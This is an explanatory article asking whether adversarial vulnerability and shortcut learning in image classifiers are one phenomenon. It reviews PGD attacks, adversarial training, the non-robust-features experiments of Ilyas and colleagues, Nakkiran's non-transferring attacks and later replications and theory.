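# Adversarial vulnerability and shortcut learning: are they the same phenomenon?

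## What are adversarial examples and shortcuts, and what would make them the same phenomenon?

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training. A program gives the network labelled pictures, scores each answer with a *loss* (a number that is high when the answer is wrong), and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent. The trained network can do very well on new pictures from the same source as the training pictures and still make mistakes that look absurd to a person. A change too faint to see can make it label a panda as a gibbon. It can also recognize a cow in a meadow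 but miss the same cow on a beach. Researchers call the altered panda picture an *adversarial example* and attribute the missed cow to *shortcut learning*, and they disagree about whether the two failures are the same phenomenon.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the original label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it to a wrong class they had chosen, and they found a barely visible one for every picture and every network they tried. A model's tendency to change its answer under small worst-case changes to its input is its adversarial vulnerability, or *brittleness*.

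The words "worst-case" matter in that definition because random changes do far less damage than crafted ones. Szegedy and colleagues found that about half of a set of handwritten digits were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, while crafted changes about a sixteenth the size brought accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how simple arithmetic can produce this difference. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε can push each one in the direction that raises the total. The total then grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight, whereas random pushes mostly cancel out. A thumbnail from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in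 ten classes, holds 3,072 numbers, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one.

The limit ε is the *perturbation budget*, and a norm measures the perturbation's size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, gives 8/255 as the customary ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, which means each colour value can change by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255. Any such budget is only a rough approximation of which changes are too small for a person to care about.

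The usual way to spend the budget is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their method. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the picture instead:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each pixel value, this tells the attacker whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
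3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back to the limit any value that has strayed further than ε from the original. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label, $S$ the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, seven of them during training and twenty in their hardest test. A single step of size ε, with no random start, is the older "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues.

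*Adversarial training* puts this attack inside the training loop. The program first perturbs each picture to raise the current network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered pictures. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack. The strength of the attack used in training matters a good deal. Networks trained against the single-step attack at this budget learned to handle its perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. Many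 published defences have looked better than they were for similar reasons. *Auto-ART* recounts that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a battery of four attacks, and found that for most of them the reported accuracy under attack was over ten percentage points too high.

An adversarial example *transfers* when it is made for one model but also fools another, separately trained model, so an attacker does not always need the target's weights. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations built for one network fooled a smaller one on 20.3% of the digits, while larger random noise fooled the smaller network on none. Some perturbations also fooled networks trained on the other half of the data, which suggests that the weaknesses are not accidents of a single training run. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar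 and colleagues, 2019) attributes transfer to *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data where the intended rule would still work. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) derives this definition by sorting decision rules into four nested levels, and illustrates it with the toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

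The widest level contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer *star* whenever there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. The next level contains the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. Some of these rely on quirks of those particular pictures and fail on new ones from the same source, which is overfitting. A narrower level contains the rules that also work on new pictures from that source. For stars and moons there are at least three: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the stars are bigger), or by position. No test on pictures from the same source can tell these rules apart. The innermost level contains the intended rule, shape, which still works when size and position change. Counting pixels and going by position are shortcuts because they pass every ordinary test but aren't the intended rule.

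A small network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on this task learned to classify the objects by their position. When they moved the objects around, it did no better than guessing. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the right cue; people assume it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point with a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The background is the wrong cue for classifying the bird, but it would be the right one if the task were to classify the habitat.

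The best-known real case is the cow on grass. It comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed three photographs to a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for cows at the seaside. Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the researchers also trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place. Its error rose from 19% at familiar locations to 41% at new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these figures to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled. So even here, scenery probably isn't the full explanation.

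The medical case is better documented. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. On the first test, ranking the X-rays only by which hospital system they came from would have scored 0.861.

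The evidence is somewhat indirect for the common claim that the pneumonia classifier learned to spot a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The token helped, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it. In a more telling experiment, they kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how unevenly the cases were split between the two hospitals. With an equal split, the pneumonia network scored 0.739 on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The gap widened as the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, although the Indiana figures are rough because they are based on only 39 pneumonia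 cases.

Researchers often describe such cases in terms of features, meaning properties of the input that a model can use. A *core feature* determines the label, while a *spurious feature* just happens to correlate with it in the training data. *DDB* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that has to sort celebrity portraits into blond and not blond. Hair colour is the core feature, and being a woman with long hair is spurious. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) adopts another definition, which splits the input into two parts, $x = (x^c, x^s)$. For a given label, the core part $x^c$ has the same distribution in training and afterwards, but the spurious part $x^s$ does not.

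These definitions usually agree, but they can classify the same feature differently. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which appear in many X-rays of collapsed lungs because doctors use them to treat the condition. A tube does not make a lung collapse, so it is spurious under the causal definition. But as long as hospitals everywhere treat the condition in the same way, the tube remains a reliable sign of it and would be core under the stability definition. The same ambiguity applies to any pattern that reliably predicts the label but that no person would accept as a reason for it.

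### Three senses of "the same"

Some shortcuts, unlike grass, are hard to see, so visibility does not reliably distinguish shortcuts from adversarial perturbations. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the training pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so that the JPEG compression settings were linked to the class, and they varied the strength of that link. The stronger the link, the more a network's answers depended on compression traces. Under strong links, its accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same link. This reliance on compression traces is a shortcut by any definition, though people looking at the pictures would be unlikely to notice the traces.

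So the question needs a more careful statement, and "the same" can mean at least three things.

Adversarial vulnerability might be a case of shortcut learning *by definition*. On this reading, a network that calls an altered picture of a panda a gibbon is following a rule that works on familiar pictures but fails under a shift that the intended rule would handle. Testing this claim requires comparing the definitions and checking whether vulnerable networks follow such rules. One clear difference is that an attacker tailors the shift to one model and one picture, whereas the shift from moving a model to a new hospital isn't tailored to either.

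Or the two might have *a common cause*, as smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease although neither is a kind of the other. The main candidates are a bias toward simple features and the packing of many features into few dimensions. Testing this requires changing the supposed cause and checking whether both failures change.

Or they might have *a common remedy*, so that reducing one reduces the other. This sense is the easiest to test because it requires no theory. Researchers can train a network to resist small perturbations, then check whether it has become better at recognizing cows on beaches.

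Writers easily switch between these senses. In their paper, Geirhos and colleagues call adversarial examples at least partly a *consequence* of shortcut learning, which is a causal claim. *Shortcuts*, a popular version that three of them wrote for The Gradient, calls adversarial examples "instances of the same underlying phenomenon", which sounds like a definition.

The most harmful confusion is between sharing a cause and sharing a remedy. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, but removing a lung tumour does nothing for the heart, because surgery treats one effect and leaves the cause alone. Adversarial training may well be similar. It penalises a network for changing its answer within a tiny box around each training picture, and a picture of a cow on sand lies far outside the box around a picture of a cow on grass. Nothing in the formula discourages the network from using the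 grass. If adversarial training fails to cure shortcuts, that is evidence against a common cause only if there are separate grounds for thinking that the training removes the proposed cause. A shared remedy does not prove a shared cause either, since paracetamol brings down fever from both influenza and malaria.

This matters to people who try to understand a model by studying what its units and layers compute. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* surveys methods for finding shortcuts, many of which map the pixels that influenced an answer so that an expert can judge whether the network relied on something sensible. An expert can recognise a photographer's tag on such a map, but not a pattern that people do not see. Ilyas and colleagues go further and argue that, while a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful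 to the network. They conclude that getting both requires changing how the network is trained.

If brittleness and shortcuts are one phenomenon, that difficulty extends to at least some shortcuts. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether the inscrutable features are real patterns in the world or artifacts of the instrument, like lens flare in a photograph. Such artifacts can also be useful for prediction. Someone who finds an inscrutable feature inside a network would want to know which it is before deciding whether to remove it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shortcuts are spread through the whole network, so there is no one obvious place to look for them. The early layers mostly pick up the spurious feature, while the late layers mostly lose the core one.

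## What does it mean to say that adversarial examples are features?

When a faint perturbation makes a network classify a frog as a horse, the network may be relying on a pattern that has nothing to do with horses, which the attacker has found. But the pattern might also be a real sign of a horse, one that occurs more often in pictures of horses than in others, even among pictures the network has never seen. In that case, the network had good reason to use the pattern, and the attacker has added it to a picture of a frog.

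Until 2019 most explanations attributed adversarial examples to blind spots caused by overfitting or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, which suggested that better training would make the problem go away. Ilyas and colleagues argued that much of the vulnerability arises because networks are sensitive to patterns that generalize well but that people do not see. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that exploit blind spots instead. In a reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that blind spots exist too, but argued that a network without any would still be vulnerable as long as it used patterns that small changes to the input can alter.

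### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal account has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks, rescaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Three definitions describe how well this number agrees with the label $y$:

- A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho$. It correlates with the correct label on the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$.
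- A feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives an attack: $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma$. Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and "inf" selects the perturbation that lowers the agreement most.
- A *useful non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can turn it against the label.

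A simple case shows how a feature can be useful without being robust. Take a fixed pattern of slight brightenings and darkenings, and measure how strongly each picture contains it. Suppose the two classes are equally common and average +*m* and −*m* on this measure, and its root mean square over all pictures is *s*. Dividing the measure by *s* gives a feature with usefulness *m*/*s*. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the measure by ε on any picture, which lowers the worst-case usefulness to (*m* − ε)/*s*. With *m* = 0.1, *s* = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the usefulness is 0.5, a strong correlation, but the worst case is −2. Usefulness depends on the size of the difference between the classes relative to the spread of the data, while robustness depends on its size relative to the budget, so even a tiny difference can be very reliable when there is no attacker.

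Ordinary training takes account only of usefulness. In this framework a classifier adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss for training it is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big]=-b\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,].$$

This expression depends on each feature only through its usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$. A furry ear and an invisible texture that correlate equally with the label therefore lower the loss by the same amount. Adversarial training does distinguish between them, because it computes the expected loss under the attacker's best perturbation of each input.

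### Taking the non-robust features out

If the account is right, then a training set in which only robust features are useful should produce a robust network by ordinary training. Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter, on the assumption that it relies mainly on robust features. They built a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10 as follows:

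1. Train a network adversarially. Its last layer but one turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, and the network's answer is a weighted sum of that list, so the list contains every feature the network uses.
2. For each training picture $x$ with label $y$, pick another training picture at random, whatever its class.
3. Alter this second picture by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until its list is close to that of $x$. In symbols, minimize $\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$ over the altered picture $x_r$.
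4. Store $x_r$ with the label $y$.
5. Train a new network on the stored pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test pictures.

The altered picture keeps the starting picture's values for the features that the filter network does not use. Because the starting picture is random, those values have no correlation with $y$. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network as the filter. The table gives the resulting networks' accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, first on unaltered pictures and then under attack at two ℓ2 budgets.

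| Training | Unaltered | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified pictures gives a fair amount of robustness, while training on the control pictures gives none. Engstrom and colleagues take this as a counterexample to any theory that some standard ingredient of training makes networks brittle regardless of the data. Training on the robustified pictures still gives much less robustness than adversarial training, and the gap looks larger in later work. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and got 2.0% accuracy under attack,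 compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the largest in the original test, so the two results are compatible. But they also found that the filtering left some non-robust features in the robustified pictures. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the training data affect how brittle a network becomes.

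### Training on labels that look wrong

The better-known experiment keeps the fragile evidence and makes everything else useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures. For each training picture $x$ of class $y$, they chose a target class $t$ and ran 100 steps of PGD to find the nearby picture that this network would most readily place in class $t$:

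$$x_{adv}=\underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L_C(x',t),$$

where $L_C$ is the network's loss. They stored $x_{adv}$ with the label $t$. To a person, the result is a picture of a frog with the label "horse". The ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.5, which, if spread evenly over the picture, changes each colour value by only about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. They then trained a new network from scratch on the set of wrong-looking pictures and tested it on ordinary test pictures with their correct labels.

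They made two such sets. In the *random* set, each picture's target is a class picked at random. In the *deterministic* set, the target is the next class on the list, so every frog is labeled "horse" and every horse is labeled "ship".

A network trained on the original CIFAR-10 pictures scored 95.3% on the test set. Networks trained on the random and deterministic sets scored 63.3% and 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%. Ilyas and colleagues also used a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and an ℓ2 budget of 3. The corresponding scores were 96.6%, 87.9% and 64.4%, though the level of chance is less clear because more than half of the original ImageNet classes behind these nine are dogs. The networks trained on the random and deterministic CIFAR-10 sets also scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result does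 not depend on a quirk of the usual test set.

Robust features can also get into the random set, so that set alone doesn't show that non-robust features are enough to classify pictures. Engstrom and colleagues give a toy example. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. The feature is robust, since no attack can change its sign. After random relabelling, half of the pictures with the label "cat" show cats and half show dogs, and likewise for the label "dog", so the feature averages zero for both labels. The attack then nudges each picture towards its new label, and the averages become +0.1 for "cat" and −0.1 for "dog". A new network can learn a perfectly robust rule from that small difference.

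Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on the two CIFAR-10 sets using only ten features he could prove were robust. Its test accuracy was 23.5% when trained on the random set and 6.81% when trained on the deterministic set. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share of the total than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, because a more complex classifier might have extracted more.

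The deterministic set is the more striking test because this leak cannot help there. In the toy example, every cat now has the label "dog" and a feature value of 0.9, and every dog has the label "cat" and a value of −0.9. The robust feature predicts every training label correctly but gives the wrong label for every test picture. A network could do very well in training by learning that frog shapes mean "horse", but it would fail almost completely on correctly labelled pictures. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained labelled 43.7% of the test pictures correctly. When they shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, it matched only 16.2% of them. So it had relied more on the invisible patterns than on the shapes, although it could have learned from either.

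They also made a deterministic set using an adversarially trained network instead of the ordinary one. Perturbations within the budget rarely change such a network's answer, so they should contain little information about the target class. A new network trained on this set scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, the reverse of the earlier result, because it had no strong evidence from fragile features and learned the shapes instead.

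The experiment also closes a gap in the definitions. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that a feature can meet the formal definition of useful and non-robust by combining a useful robust signal with a useless fragile one. If networks relied only on such combinations, an attack would change just the useless part, and a network trained on the deterministic set would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail the test. The network passes, so at least some of the fragile signals are useful on their own.

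### Why adversarial examples transfer

This account readily explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a fragile pattern correlates with horses in the pictures themselves, two networks trained separately on such pictures will probably both learn it, and a perturbation that imitates the pattern will then fool both. A perturbation that exploited a flaw peculiar to one network's weights would fool another network only by chance.

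Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures, or ways of arranging a network's layers. They made the deterministic set with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and trained each architecture on it. Each architecture's accuracy on the original test pictures shows how readily it learns the ResNet-50's fragile features. They then counted how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same five architectures. The architectures that had learned more from the deterministic set were also fooled more often.

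Five points on a graph are weak evidence, and a design that resembles the ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for reasons unrelated to features of the data. But Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples so that they would not transfer, and new networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary pictures. When Engstrom and colleagues added his set to the graph, it fell on the same line.

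### Two clouds of points

To be able to prove something, Ilyas and colleagues turned to an artificial problem in which two classes form two clouds of points with the same shape, centred on $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$. Each label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\cdot\mu_*,\,\Sigma_*),$$

a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes how far the points spread in each direction. A learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, meaning that it takes the values under which the observed points are most probable. It classifies a new point by the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

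The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides by the variance, so it gives a large weight to directions in which the clouds are thin. This is sensible, because a small displacement in a thin direction is strong evidence of which cloud a point belongs to. In effect, the learner measures a step in standard deviations of the data (the Mahalanobis distance), while the attacker's budget is in ordinary ℓ2 length. A step in a thin direction can therefore be short in ℓ2 length but span many standard deviations, and in this model that mismatch is what makes a feature non-robust.

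Theorem 1 puts a number on the mismatch. The attacker tries to raise the learner's loss but pays a penalty for the size of the perturbation, at a rate $C$ that must be at least 1 divided by the smallest variance. If the learner has found the true $\mu_*$ and $\Sigma_*$, the attack raises its loss by

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}-\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $I$ is the identity matrix and "tr" is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a fixed total variance $k$, the extra loss is smallest when $\Sigma_*=\frac{k}{d}I$, which means perfectly round clouds. Then the data's own distances and the attacker's agree up to a scale factor.

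In the formula, each axis with variance $\sigma$ adds $\big(\frac{C\sigma}{C\sigma-1}\big)^2-1$ to the loss, which grows without bound as $\sigma$ falls towards $1/C$. In two dimensions with $C=4$, variances of 1 and 1 add about 1.6 in total, while variances of 1.7 and 0.3, which have the same sum, add about 35.

Adversarial training changes the shape that the learner attributes to the clouds. According to Theorem 2, for small budgets it still finds the true centres, but its covariance estimate becomes

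$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. The added multiple of $I$ makes the clouds look rounder than they are, so the thin directions lose weight. The classifier becomes harder to attack and, because those directions were informative, less accurate, as adversarially trained networks are on CIFAR-10. The trade-off is not inevitable, however. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a pair of distributions for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and ordinary training misses it.

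The formula in Theorem 1 does not include the centres $\mu_*$, which limits it as a model of misclassification. A thin direction raises the loss equally whether or not the two clouds differ along it. But if they don't differ, the classifier gives that direction no weight, and no attack along it could change an answer. The loss therefore measures how badly a perturbed point fits the learned cloud, not how often the classifier errs. The theorem illustrates the account well but adds little evidence for it.

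### Replications and later theory

Other groups have since repeated the experiment on wrong-looking labels many times. Crawford and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10 that networks can learn from both the random and the deterministic set. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, tried more kinds of perturbation and added two simpler collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). Each cell in the table gives the test accuracy with random targets, followed by the accuracy with deterministic targets. All three collections have ten classes.

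| Pictures | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget | Only a few pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% / 42.8% | 77.2% / 51.5% | 54.9% / 16.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% / 25.1% | 61.4% / 22.9% | 10.5% / 1.31% |
| MNIST | 92.9% / 38.4% | 89.1% / 10.3% | 28.4% / 0.71% |

The CIFAR-10 results hold up well, but the deterministic result is far from universal. On MNIST, accuracy drops to chance under an ℓ∞ budget, and to almost zero when the attacker may change only a few pixels. In the few-pixel case, the network evidently learned to give the visible digits their wrong training labels. How much a network learns from fragile patterns when visible ones conflict with them depends on the images and the attack.

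Kumano and colleagues also put the perturbations on noise instead of photographs, so the networks could not learn from visible content. Networks trained on this noise classified 26% to 33% of real MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pictures correctly, but did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images. Their networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. They conclude that only non-robust features can explain these scores, which is too strong for random targets, given the leak that Goh measured. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%, as expected if it discards useful features.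 It raised accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded slides from 24.89% to 45.78%, so the discarded features seem to be fragile to ordinary image degradation as well as to adversarial changes.

Why can a network learn about horses from frogs with an invisible addition? Kumano and colleagues worked out an answer for a network with one hidden layer, two classes, and training pictures that are nearly at right angles to each other as lists of numbers. After long enough training, such a network classifies a picture $z$ by the sign of

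$$f^{bdy}(z)=\sum_n\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle,$$

where the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights and $\langle x_n,z\rangle$ measures the similarity between $z$ and the training picture $x_n$. The most efficient way to raise this sum is to add a small multiple of $\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n$ to the picture. So the perturbation, which looks like noise, is a faint overlay of the whole training set, with the pictures of one class added and those of the other subtracted.

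A second network trained on pictures perturbed in this way, with labels $y_n^{adv}$, classifies $z$ by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda_n^{adv}\,y_n^{adv}\,\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda_n^{adv}}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{f^{bdy}(z)}{\big\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}.$$

The left-hand term comes from the visible pictures with their wrong labels. The right-hand term comes from the perturbations, and its sign matches the first network's answer. If the labels are random, the visible pictures' contributions mostly cancel, while the perturbations' contributions add up because every picture has the same perturbation apart from its sign, which always matches the label. The perturbations' advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of pictures, until the second network agrees with the first on nearly everything.

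This explains the random set well and the deterministic set poorly. When the labels are systematically wrong, the visible pictures don't cancel out and all push the network towards the wrong answer. To cover that case, Kumano and colleagues had to assume that ordinary networks concentrate on non-robust features, which comes close to assuming what the deterministic experiment was meant to show. The proof also requires much smaller perturbations than attackers use in practice.

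The same three researchers removed several of these restrictions in a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024). It covers any data distribution and any budget, at the price of a very wide hidden layer. For the simplest loss, the perturbation $r_n$ of picture $x_n$ points in the direction

$$\frac{T_f}{N}\sum_k y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k+\xi_n,$$

where $T_f$ is the training time, $N$ is the number of pictures, and $\Phi$ is a positive weight that is larger for pictures more like $x_n$. The remainder $\xi_n$ matters less as the training time and the number of pixels grow. The perturbation is again an overlay of the training pictures. The two networks then provably agree, with high probability, on any picture that lies far enough from both decision boundaries, provided that two sums of this kind have the same sign. The width that the proof requires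 grows with the square of the number of input values, which for CIFAR-10 means millions of hidden units, although 100 units were enough in a test with 100 inputs. The theory is also silent about textures and shapes, because the only "features" in a network this shallow are the training pictures themselves.

Both papers prove that a second network will agree with the first, whether or not the first has learned anything true. In one of their experiments, the original images were random noise with random labels. A second network, trained only on other noise with perturbations added, reproduced up to 99% of those labels. So a network's ability to learn from perturbations does not by itself show that they contain real regularities. The evidence that they do is the accuracy on test pictures that neither network had seen, since memorizing arbitrary training labels would not help there.

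## Which adversarial examples are not explained by predictive features?

Ordinary attacks add some patterns that predict the label, but an attack may not need them. A network could also have weak points that don't correspond to anything in the data. Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial example an *adversarial bug* if it fools a network without adding or removing a predictive pattern.

### Fooling one network and no other

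When an ordinary attack turns a dog into an aeroplane, it may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted an attack that leaves out such clues. He trained ten extra networks of the same design as the one under attack, each from different random starting weights. His attack then looks for a picture $x$ within the budget that minimizes

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

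where $f$ is the attacked network, the $f_i$ are the ten others, $t$ is the attacker's target class and $y$ is the correct one. The left-hand term is low when $f$ answers "aeroplane", and the right-hand term is low when the other ten still answer "dog". A blue tint that all eleven networks associate with aeroplanes lowers the left-hand term but raises the right-hand one, so the attack has to find something else.

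The attack nearly always succeeds. Nakkiran tested the resulting adversarial examples on a newly trained network that was not used in the attack, and repeated the relabelling experiment in which every frog is labelled "horse". The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of a network trained on such a set, first on the correct test labels and then on test labels shifted in the same way as the training labels. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2.

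| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

An attacker who avoids the shared patterns can still fool the original network almost as well, but the resulting examples no longer transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing that holds for real data.

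The 2.5% slightly overstates the case, however. The right-hand term in the formula also favours perturbations that raise the other ten networks' confidence in "dog", so the attack may add fragile signs of the *original* class. A network trained on the relabelled set would learn to associate those signs with the wrong class, as it already does with the visible shapes. Crawford and colleagues ran a version that avoids this problem by assigning the target classes at random, so that signs of the original class don't help predict the label. A network trained on the non-transferring examples scored 11.3%, where guessing gives 10%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary attacks. The non-transferring perturbations therefore contain hardly any usable signs of the target class.

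Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist, but replied that ordinary attacks must still contain more than a trace of useful patterns. Otherwise, they argued, a network trained on the relabelled set would rely mainly on the visible shapes. That did not happen in their own experiment, but it did in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

### How often attacks rely on bugs

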